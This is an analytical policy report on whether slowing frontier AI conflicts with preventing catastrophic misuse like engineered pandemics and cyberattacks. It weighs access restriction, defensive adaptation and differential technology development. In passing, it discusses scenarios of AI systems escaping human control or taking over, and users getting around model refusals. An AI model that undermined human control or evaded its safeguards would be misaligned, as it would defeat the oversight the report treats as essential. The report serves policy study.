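# Is there a real trade-off between slowing AI development and preventing catastrophic misuse such as engineered pandemics?

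## What slowing AI and preventing misuse mean, and what would count as a trade-off

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Debate about catastrophe from such models centres on two fears, both covered in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they might lose control of it. Many who fear a loss of control want developers to slow down. Many who fear an engineered pandemic, or a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, want better defences soon, and some hope that more capable AI will help provide them. A trade-off exists if meeting one of these demands makes the other harder to meet. Whether it does depends on what people slow, who slows it, and how an attack and a defence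 would work.

### What can be slowed, and by whom

A developer trains a model by using very large amounts of data to adjust its parameters, or weights, and then releases it to users. Some time later, models of similar ability tend to become available for anyone to download. Policy can slow the training, the release or the spread of downloadable models.

Slowing training delays more capable models for attackers and defenders alike. In the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes a general fall in funding, a shift of effort from riskier to safer research, and a halt to some category of work until its safety is well established. A limit on computing power would have a similar effect, though perhaps an incomplete one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains have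 come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use. A cap on the size of training runs alone would not restrict either of these.

Slowing release, or slowing access, means that the developer keeps the finished model but delays or limits other people's use of it. One form is trusted access, in which vetted users get capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. This can favour defenders, who may work with the model before attackers do. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the model is already running inside the company. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

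The spread of copies is a separate issue. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues explain that misuse of such models is hard to stop because the developer cannot recall the files, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, so a new capability usually takes some time to become freely available. Developers can lengthen that delay by withholding weights and by protecting closed models from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any publicly available one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind up to December 2025.

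A government could keep the most dangerous models from becoming widely available without restricting training. It could also stop a large training run while existing models continue to spread, but the pause would not prevent any attack that those models make possible.

It also matters who slows down. If one firm does, its competitors continue, and they mostly determine when attackers get a given capability. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that pressure to slow down would fall mainly on American developers and the most careful companies, so that reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. A single country can bind all the firms on its territory, which solves part of the problem, but downloaded weights cross borders. A slowdown by everyone would avoid both problems but is the hardest to arrange, though Grace thinks people exaggerate the difficulty. One of her examples is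 human genetic manipulation, which has economic value but which, to her knowledge, countries barely pursue, even though they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it. It is doubtful that frontier AI is similar in this respect, given how much money now depends on it.

### Misuse and loss of control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the system pursues goals that differ from what people intended and causes harm despite their good intentions. The extreme outcome is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say this requires a system that is capable of undermining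 human control, has a propensity to do so, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity.

Grey and Segerie put the threshold for catastrophic misuse at roughly a tenth of the world's population, with eventual recovery still possible. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses "catastrophic" for attacks that kill thousands or millions. This report uses the broader sense for convenience and defines catastrophic misuse as people deliberately using AI to cause mass death or comparable damage. An engineered pandemic could pass either threshold, but a cyberattack would probably have to disable essential services for a long time to pass even the lower one.

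The categories overlap, as Grey and Segerie stress. A malicious person could instruct a system to escape oversight, and a system outside human control could make weapons. They are kept apart because the remedies differ. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023), a short forum post, argues that a developer can control misuse by restricting access but cannot control accidents that way. A model with harmful aims of its own is dangerous even when only its makers can use it, and a perfectly obedient model gives no protection against a user who wants to kill people.

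### What an attacker needs and where defence acts

To start a pandemic on purpose, a person needs intent, knowledge, materials and equipment, and the practical skill to carry out difficult laboratory work. Lacking any one of these can stop the attempt. AI bears most directly on knowledge, and to some extent on skill, because it can help diagnose failed experiments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a recent warning from an international group of experts that AI's improving performance in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Bengio and colleagues record other experts' reply that getting equipment and regulated materials and executing complex procedures remain serious obstacles for a novice.

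Materials hardly matter in a cyberattack. The attacker needs to know of a weakness in the target's systems and have the skill to exploit it over many steps without failing or being noticed. Because this work is done on a computer, AI can both advise the attacker and do part of the work. Bengio and colleagues found that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs.

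Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with AI than with the other means available. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have access to a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. In biology they often set harmless stand-in tasks, because a realistic trial could break national law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. A model that answers dangerous questions accurately may give little uplift if a textbook is just as useful. Uplift also varies with the person, and specialists still disagree on whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or mainly brings an attack within novices' reach. In judging a slowdown, the relevant uplift is how much more a person could have done with the delayed model than with the models already in circulation.

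Defenders can act to prevent an attack, detect it, or respond once it is under way. The table gives examples, nearly all from Bengio and colleagues.

| | Pandemic | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Screening of orders for made-to-order DNA, and of the customers who place them | Stronger log-in checks; regular searches for weaknesses, and repairs before anyone exploits them |
| Detection | Disease surveillance that picks up an outbreak early | Monitoring for unusual activity and malicious software |
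| Response | Contact tracing, quarantine, stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and equipment | Isolation of infected systems; recovery of data from offline backups |

Measures like these differ in kind from slowing AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish the older approach of trying to influence which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread from adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They present adaptation as a complement to the older approach, and argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

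AI can itself strengthen the defences in the table, but the same advance may also help attackers. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more is called the offence–defence balance. A model that finds weaknesses in software, for example, is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Bengio and colleagues hold that the balance depends partly on choices about access, research funding and standards. They say attackers have one advantage because they can simply try an AI tool, whereas operators of critical services need proof that it is reliable before they adopt it and lack standard ways to get that proof. For biology, they cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The balance may well differ between software security and biology, so an argument about slowing AI could hold for only one of them.

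### Three senses of trade-off

A trade-off between slowing AI and preventing misuse may mean that the aims themselves conflict, so that even the best available policy could not do more for one without giving up some of the other. Suppose that malicious people could already make some dangerous pathogen, and that only a model more capable than any in existence could design a remedy in time. Every month of delay in training would then prolong the exposure, whatever else governments did. The claim that the aims conflict in this way is a strong one, and evidence of tension between them does not establish it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine a related problem in *The AGI alignment tradeoff*: AI that reliably does what people want is less likely to escape control, but it also serves people who want terrible things. They consider both risks severe and in tension, but conclude that it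 is possible in principle to align AI in ways that do not increase misuse. They treat how particular techniques perform as a separate, empirical question.

A more modest claim is that a particular pause or safeguard harms the other aim. If a company suspended all use of its newest model, including by a team searching hospital software for weaknesses, defence would suffer. But exempting that team would remove most of the harm, so the fault would lie in the pause's design. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions on AI for cyber offence could slow the spread of defensive technology, because offence and defence rely on many of the same methods. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this general pattern the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". The closer a restriction comes to a model's core capabilities, the less targeted it tends to be and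 the more good uses it blocks. Slowing training is about as untargeted as a restriction can get. Preventing misuse can also undermine a slowdown, as when a crash programme to build defensive AI speeds up AI development.

Finally, the aims may compete for money, staff or political attention. A legislature with time for one AI bill this year may have to choose between a limit on training and a law on DNA screening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues along these lines that extreme risks may be real but more urgent harms from AI should come first, especially as researchers face tighter resources. It compares extreme risks with present-day harms in general, so pandemic prevention is only one of the efforts that might benefit. Almost any two worthwhile causes can compete in this way, and a larger budget eases the competition, so it reveals little about whether the speed of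 AI development matters to defenders.

Governments can slow AI and work to prevent misuse at the same time. For example, they can fund disease surveillance in the same year that they limit training. simeon_c observes that, apart from the question of speed, most measures serve both aims, including audits, licences, closed weights, rules on computing power, and work to make models harder to trick. The possible trade-off concerns speed itself. To find what defenders lose from slowing AI, we have to compare the world with the delay to the world without it, holding the other defences fixed.

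Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent, that better screening would cut it to 0.6 per cent, and that a new model would help defenders cut it further to 0.5 per cent. A government that introduces screening and delays the model ends up at 0.6 per cent. The world is safer than before, but for each year of the delay the risk is 0.1 percentage points higher than it would have been with the model. If the model would instead have helped attackers more and raised the chance to 0.8 per cent, the same delay would keep the yearly risk 0.2 points lower. The government can combine screening with delay in both cases, so the fact that the two policies are compatible does not show whether there is a trade-off. Even if delay does deprive defenders of a useful model, slowing could still be the right choice if it reduced the risk of losing control of AI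 by enough to outweigh that harm.

Four views recur. The first is that society can manage misuse without slowing AI. Its supporters can cite Toner, who wants society to build defences during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She thinks this is a better strategy than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from most people indefinitely, but warns that it may fail, especially if AI advances very quickly. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, supports a second view, that slowing AI also lowers the risk of misuse, because faster science brings the knowledge needed for extreme pathogens closer. The third view is that delay prolongs the world's exposure to dangers that advanced AI could reduce, some of which accumulate each year. Grace lists a version of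 this among the objections to slowing that she had heard. Fourth, simeon_c points out that a developer who fears what others would do with powerful AI, and who trusts its own intentions, has a reason to race, which leaves less time to prevent a loss of control.

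## The view that misuse can be handled without slowing AI

Governments could let developers keep training more capable models and deal with misuse separately. One policy is to try to keep dangerous models away from malicious people. Another is to assume that such people will get them, and to strengthen society's defences before they do. Supporters of the two policies disagree sharply about access to models, but neither policy requires slowing AI development.

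### The plan to keep dangerous models out of reach

An unusually explicit plan for restricting access comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare advanced AI chips to enriched uranium and call their approach nonproliferation, after the policy of limiting who can acquire nuclear weapons. It has three parts:

- **Compute security** means knowing where the most powerful chips are. Sellers would need a licence, inspectors would check that chips had stayed where the buyer declared them, and a chip could disable itself if someone moved it to a forbidden country.
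- **Information security** means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks.
- **AI security** means safeguards that let companies detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim these measures at terrorists and small rogue states, and do not expect them to stop a superpower. They say that securing model weights against the most capable states could take years and would drive many foreign researchers out of American companies. They also reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and states cannot verify that their rivals have stopped.

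### Toner's argument from falling costs

Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts most of the reasoning behind this plan. She agrees that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, that the world cannot currently prevent them reliably, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict and lasting limits on access can manage the danger.

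Her objection starts from two trends. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops quickly. Bernardi and colleagues attribute this drop to more efficient training methods and better hardware. They cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If that rate held, a capability that first cost $1 billion would cost $1 million after six years. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because a rich developer can train an equivalent model and publish the weights well before a small group could afford to train its own.

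Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target moves with the most advanced systems. For example, a government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can watch the few computing clusters large enough to train the best models. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

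Toner thinks the comparison with uranium fails because the computing power needed for a given AI task keeps falling. It often takes only a couple of years, she says, before a task that needed a world-class cluster will run on a gaming chip in a laptop. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but they cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement.

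Toner would use the adaptation buffer to build defences. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and encourage companies to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. In biology, they could expand screening, surveillance and stockpiles. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. Some of these measures need no advanced AI. Work can also begin before a capability exists, as soon as tests allow a clear forecast of it. In 2025 she thought such a forecast was already possible for models that help novices make known pathogens.

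### Defences outside the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to concentrate on defences outside the model. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. Training it to refuse anything suspicious will frustrate many honest users and still miss some criminals. Mail filters, secure browsers and staff training work against a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the points where people buy materials.

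Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), has more confidence in safeguards on closed models. He says developers can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so, by combining safer training, filters and user monitoring. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one whose developer neglected these measures. If he is right, safeguards can provide substantial protection during the buffer, but other defences will be needed once the dangerous capability spreads.

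Bernardi and colleagues sort those other defences into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when they interrupt an attack. For example, a terrorist group might want to use AI to shut down a power grid. Agreements between countries to prosecute such attackers, and better detection of intruders, may deter the group or stop it early (avoidance). If it goes ahead, operators may already have used AI to find and repair the weaknesses it hoped to exploit (defence). If the grid fails, backup power can keep hospitals running while engineers follow a rehearsed repair plan (remedy).

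Many such defences would be worth having even if AI did not exist. *AI Could Break Things*, an essay on the blog amistrongeryet, points out that the world spent trillions of dollars coping with Covid yet neglects fairly cheap protection against the next respiratory virus, natural or engineered. If fears about AI proved exaggerated, this protection would still do some good, whereas a pause would have delayed useful technology for little benefit.

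### Differential technology development

The idea of developing protection before the danger arrives predates the debate about language models. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent the invention of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, a broad vaccine is worth much more if it exists before someone can easily make the pathogen.

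Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They write that one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending against its effects, or replacing it as a less risky alternative, as low-emission energy sources replace fossil fuels. They think the principle can be useful even when a harmful technology has spread widely, but to apply it, people must be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

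Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more libertarian form in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his programme "d/acc", in which "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, including in biology and computer security, without giving control to a central authority. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they urge governments to encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and give defenders access to them. They suggest that freely available models may lag behind the most advanced ones, so defenders could use the best systems to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can find them with weaker systems.

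The principle is hard to apply to frontier AI, because the same training run can make a model more helpful with both vaccines and pathogens. A government usually cannot speed up one and hold back the other during training, so it has to favour defence afterwards, by deciding who gets the model first and paying people to build protective tools with it.

The principle also does not rule out slowing AI. Bostrom's and Sandbrink's versions both allow for delaying dangerous technologies. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He would favour this if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak.

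### Testing the premises

Put as an argument against the need for a slowdown, the view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, so dangerous capabilities will eventually spread.
2. Efforts to prevent that spread permanently will become more invasive and less effective.
3. Defenders will have enough warning, and enough time before the spread, to act.
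4. The defences they build will keep the risk acceptably low after the spread.
5. Misuse therefore gives no reason to slow frontier development.

The evidence for falling costs is fairly strong. At any given time, more computing power produces a better model, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation above 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But over the years developers need less computing power to reach the same level, so controlling the chips may not control a given capability for long. The GPT-3 example concerns general language performance, so it does not show exactly how fast the cost of the skills needed for an attack is falling. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most.

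Whether restriction is bound to fail depends on what counts as success. If a single leaked copy of a dangerous model counts as failure, no system of licences and inspections is likely to succeed for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only partial success for some of their measures. For instance, they say features built into chips would reduce the expected number of working chips that smugglers obtain, and would supplement export controls rather than replace them. A leaky system that delays most attackers for two years could be well worth having if defenders use that time.

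Restrictions also create risks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies may offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single weakness could affect them all. They also fear that officials will need ever wider powers to keep restrictions working. An episode in 2026 gives some support to the worry that such powers will be used arbitrarily. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how the American government banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, less than two weeks after setting up a voluntary review process. It lifted the ban at the end of June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions on access excessive and probably harmful to security in the long run.

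The assumption that defenders will have enough warning looks weaker. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. If two researchers who follow the field closely underestimated this, a water company or a health ministry can hardly count on doing better. Warning also depends on what developers disclose. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that discovers dangerous biological capabilities in its next model may hesitate to tell the government if no law requires it to. Defenders can also lose their warning time without any new model. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

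Even with good warning, defenders may not finish in time. In computer security, the two camps disagree largely because they have different systems in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that programmers have for years had automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided human. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be resilient. They worry about power and water systems, where operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because the equipment cannot be switched off or its supplier has gone out of business. Both accounts are plausible, and together they suggest that a short buffer may be enough for well-maintained software but not for old infrastructure. Narayanan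 and Kapoor now consider it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

This view is harder to defend for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that a few weeks with a private version of Mythos may have been enough for the defenders of important software. But vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer, so governments would have to start well before a dangerous model appears. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a pathogen multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controls on materials and equipment work against every would-be bioterrorist, whether or not they use AI. This is a good reason to adopt such controls, but it does not show that they would be enough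 if AI greatly increased the number of people able to attempt an attack.

It is also unclear whether governments will do the work. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking after they were widely understood. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They explain that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes weary security staff facing flaws that AI finds faster than many organisations can repair them. That is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect if the buffer were too short or people had wasted it. Measuring preparedness would help distinguish between these two explanations. The *Societal Capacity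 Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure it, starting by defining the shock that a society should be able to withstand.

### Permanent restriction and slower development

Even if all four premises were true, they would support a weaker conclusion than some people draw from them. Toner objects to permanent restriction, but she does not argue that delaying a dangerous capability would leave defenders no better off.

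Her own caveats give some reasons to slow AI. She worries that very fast progress would bring several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also favours modest delays in wide availability, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want something similar, and that they worry at least as much about AI escaping control as about terrorists. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and so end up seeming to demand permanent surveillance.

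The effect of a slowdown on the buffer depends on who takes part. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals need three years to secure their networks, and that a dangerous hacking capability will reach the frontier in one year and everyone else in two. The hospitals will be exposed for a year. If all developers slow down enough to delay both dates by a year, the exposure disappears, provided the hospitals keep working at the same pace. If only the leading company slows down, its competitors may still make the capability widely available in two years. The hospitals are then exposed for just as long, and they may also lose the early warning from tests of the leader's model. A general slowdown would help less, or even do harm, if the hospitals needed the delayed model to secure their networks.

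Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of dangerous tools, she says, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and expect many of the same defences to help against it. But they concede that although making powerful models widely available, including as open weights, may strengthen society against misuse, it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one were ever built. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

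## The view that slowing AI also lowers the risk of misuse

Toner argues that a modest delay would give defenders longer to prepare for capabilities that are about to spread. The online essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* gives a broader reason for caution, based on AI's effect on science as a whole. It argues that AI will make the biological danger worse until it is powerful enough to shut down dangerous research or invent countermeasures. The essay is a reply to people who want to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, soon. They fear that humanity will otherwise destroy itself, most likely with an engineered disease, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent this.

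### Dangerous knowledge as a by-product of science

People who favour speed often imagine that AI models will accelerate defensive research while refusing to help anyone make a weapon. The essayist's two minor objections are that users find ways around refusals and that, even if the leading company prevented this, at least one of its competitors probably would not. The main objection, which would hold even if every model refused every dangerous request, is that AI speeds up science in general. The essayist thinks it impossible to advance biology without also discovering the facts that a weapon-maker needs.

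The essayist says that an expert biologist who wanted to kill everyone would fail in 2026, because nobody yet understands enough biology to design a pathogen that could do it. Without AI, humanity would probably acquire that knowledge within a hundred years. If AI compresses that century of progress into a decade, the biologist could succeed by 2036, even without help from any AI system.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had described a similar danger without reference to AI. He wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that could credibly start a new pandemic, but that well-meaning researchers were trying to identify some and planned to publish their findings. He worried most about "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake and whom no threat of punishment will deter. Most of them cannot do original research, but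 a few could use other people's. Scientists' published discoveries may matter more to these attackers than any explanation they could get from a chatbot.

Esvelt also says that a typical advance in biological technique took about a year to spread from a leading laboratory to others, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. The essayist fears that AI will shorten such intervals. Governments would then have less time between the first warning from top scientists and the time when almost anyone could misuse the discovery.

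The mechanism is plausible, but the essayist assumes a tenfold acceleration for the sake of argument and offers no evidence for that figure. Biologists still have to run experiments, and better planning by AI does not make cells grow faster. If AI only doubled the pace, a century of progress would take fifty years rather than ten.

The essay also concerns human extinction, whereas an attack could cause mass death with far less than extinction would require. One commenter on the essay suspects that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades but have had no reason to do it. That is speculation, but if existing knowledge is enough for a catastrophe, part of the danger does not depend on new science. Slowing AI could reduce this part only by limiting how much AI helps attackers use existing knowledge.

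The essayist argues that the offence–defence balance is irrelevant here, because the present ability to cause extinction is roughly zero and more knowledge can only raise it. This goes too far, since whether a pathogen can kill everyone depends partly on how well people can protect themselves, which the same scientific progress can improve.

### Risk per year and risk per unit of progress

The essayist is confident that a 2036 with rapid AI progress would face more biological risk than a 2036 in which AI had stopped improving. But the essayist is unsure whether it would be more dangerous than a 2126 in which scientists had done the same research without AI at the ordinary pace, since AI scientists might do that research more safely than human ones. In the essayist's view, then, rapid AI progress would raise the risk per year, but might not raise the risk per unit of scientific progress.

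An invented example shows how much these two measures can differ. Suppose a year of research at today's pace has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophic attack, and humanity will eventually do a hundred times that much research. In the last column of the table, defenders also make any given piece of research 5 per cent less dangerous each calendar year.

| Pace of research | Years needed | Risk per year at the start | Total risk if defences stay the same | Total risk if defences improve every year |
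|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the present pace | 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Five times the present pace | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Present pace | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.0% |

Slowing research from ten times the present pace to five times halves the risk per year. If defences don't change, the total risk stays at 9.5 per cent because scientists still do the same research. People alive during the next decade are safer, but humanity is no more likely to get through the century's worth of discoveries. The total risk falls only if somebody uses the extra years to make the discoveries less dangerous.

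The last column assumes that AI accelerates biological research but not the work of managing it, as one commenter on the essay pointed out. If AI sped up both equally, the total risk would again be the same at every pace, and if it helped defenders more, the fastest pace could be the safest. The assumption seems reasonable for legislation, treaty negotiations and factory construction, which are unlikely to move ten times faster because laboratories do. It is weaker for vaccine design and the analysis of disease data, where AI might help defenders directly.

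### The passage to superintelligence

The table assigns a risk to each new piece of research, but dangerous knowledge may remain dangerous every year until something makes it harmless. The essayist thinks only an AI that controls what everybody does with science could remove the danger completely. Governments should try to stop terrorists, but AI will make this harder. If a government instead used AI to control everyone else, citizens might have a say in their own lives only on election day, which the essayist does not consider a happy ending.

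On this view, a dangerous period begins when AI can speed up biological research and ends when a superintelligence controls the world. If the risk of a catastrophic attack during this period is 1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 2 per cent over two years and about 18 per cent over twenty. A shorter period is therefore better if biological risk is the only concern.

A quick transition to superintelligence also leaves little time to learn how to make it do what people want, or to decide what it should do. The essayist concludes that biological risk from AI is lowest in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest. People who think a takeover is unlikely tend to expect slower progress, so they should expect AI to increase biological danger long before it can protect anyone from that danger.

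This part of the essay fits poorly with the claim that slowing AI lowers the risk of misuse. Slowing AI before it has much effect on biology postpones the dangerous period, but slowing it after that period has begun makes the period longer. The essayist can still advise against hurrying at that stage, but mainly because of the takeover risk. If nothing short of a superintelligence could end the biological danger, slowing AI and preventing misuse would conflict in the strong sense, and even a carefully designed pause would not remove the conflict.

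There is good reason to doubt that only a superintelligence could prevent catastrophic misuse. The essayist asks what would eliminate extinction risk entirely, a standard that almost nothing short of total control could meet. A society might accept a very small remaining risk, as it does with nuclear power, and reach that level with ordinary public-health measures. In that case, a slowdown during the dangerous period could help by giving people more time to put those measures in place before AI made attacks even easier.

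### Steering, early access and the internet

One commenter accepts most of the analysis but argues that there are choices beyond whether to accelerate AI. Developers could collect data and train models specifically for defence. Governments could use AI to foresee dangerous technologies and detect attack preparations. The commenter thinks these measures could delay the danger considerably, though not forever.

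The same commenter concedes that steering is hard, especially for many countries over a long period, and that better surveillance is frightening in its own way. Steering also doesn't remove the essayist's main mechanism, because training one model to watch for outbreaks does not stop other models from advancing biology in general. But it weakens the conclusion that only total control can help. A government could both steer AI and slow it, so this objection is a stronger argument against relying on speed alone than against slowing down.

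Another objection, from a commenter, is that defenders can fix every software flaw Mythos can find if they get it even slightly before attackers do. The protective use of the technology then comes before the harmful one. The commenter argues that the essayist would have to show that this cannot happen with future dangers, and calls that essentially impossible to show.

It is fair to ask for evidence in each case, but the success of early access in software would tell us little about biology, where defences take much longer to build. According to a comment elsewhere in the discussion, defence should win in most of computer security, but nobody knows whether it will in biology, and what is known is discouraging. The United States is also less prepared for a pandemic than before Covid, according to the same comment, because public trust has fallen and health budgets have shrunk. Early access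 also controls only who uses a model first, so it cannot give defenders a lead over attackers who read the published results of AI-assisted science, unless the defenders have already used the model to develop countermeasures.

A third critic compares AI with the internet, which has made it easier to adopt violent ideas, pursue an obsession without interruption, find others who share it, and learn about laboratory work. The critic guesses that the internet has at least quadrupled the risk of somebody making a dangerous pathogen. The critic says that, by the essayist's reasoning, people should have shut down the internet in 1995. Hardly anyone believes that, so the critic suspects that opponents of AI are using biology to support a conclusion they reached for other reasons.

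The comparison does show that an increase in biological risk is not enough reason to reject a technology. Quadrupling a tiny risk may leave it tiny, and the internet has had enormous benefits. But the essayist makes a narrower claim, that accelerating AI is a poor way to reduce biological risk. The same claim about the internet would be that nobody should have rushed to build it to protect against pandemics, which is true if the critic's own estimate is roughly right. The essayist also admits having no settled view on whether biology research in general does more harm than good.

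Motives do not affect whether an argument is sound. But the critic is right that a request for delay would be more convincing if it came from a specialist in biological defence who named the countermeasures and said that people would be safe once they existed.

### Esvelt's conditions for delay

Esvelt comes close to meeting this demand. In his plan, governments delay access to pandemic agents while they build systems to detect outbreaks and prevent nearly all infections. Several measures would delay access. A treaty modelled on the nuclear test bans would stop experiments meant to identify viruses that could cause pandemics. Laboratories would be liable for catastrophic accidents and have to insure against them. All suppliers of made-to-order DNA would screen their orders, which he estimates could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

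The rest of the plan describes how to use that time. Laboratories would routinely sequence all the genetic material in samples to detect any spreading threat, including one nobody had thought to look for. Essential workers would have comfortable, reliable respirators, so that food, water, power and policing continued. Lamps giving off a form of ultraviolet light that appears harmless to people would destroy most airborne germs indoors. Esvelt emphasises equipment because a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine. In 2022 he thought this technology was already within reach, for a tiny fraction of what countries spend on defence.

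He wants the restrictions to last until reliable ways of containing pandemic viruses are available worldwide. This gives the delay a purpose and a condition for ending it. If governments restricted access without building the defences, they would postpone an attack, which is worth something, but the world would be just as vulnerable when it came. The table's column for unchanged defences shows this outcome.

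Esvelt's plan concerns access to pathogens, not AI, and only partly supports the case for slowing AI. It suggests that defences could end the dangerous period without a superintelligence, but that they would take years to install. If AI is bringing the danger closer, slowing it could leave more time for that work. But Esvelt's restrictions are much more selective than a limit on training, since he expects the treaty to delay the spread of dangerous agents without holding back beneficial research. Anyone who wants to slow AI because of pandemics therefore needs to explain why these narrower restrictions would not be enough. Two possible reasons are that governments may never agree on them, and that AI may make so many discoveries that nobody can tell in time which experiments to ban.

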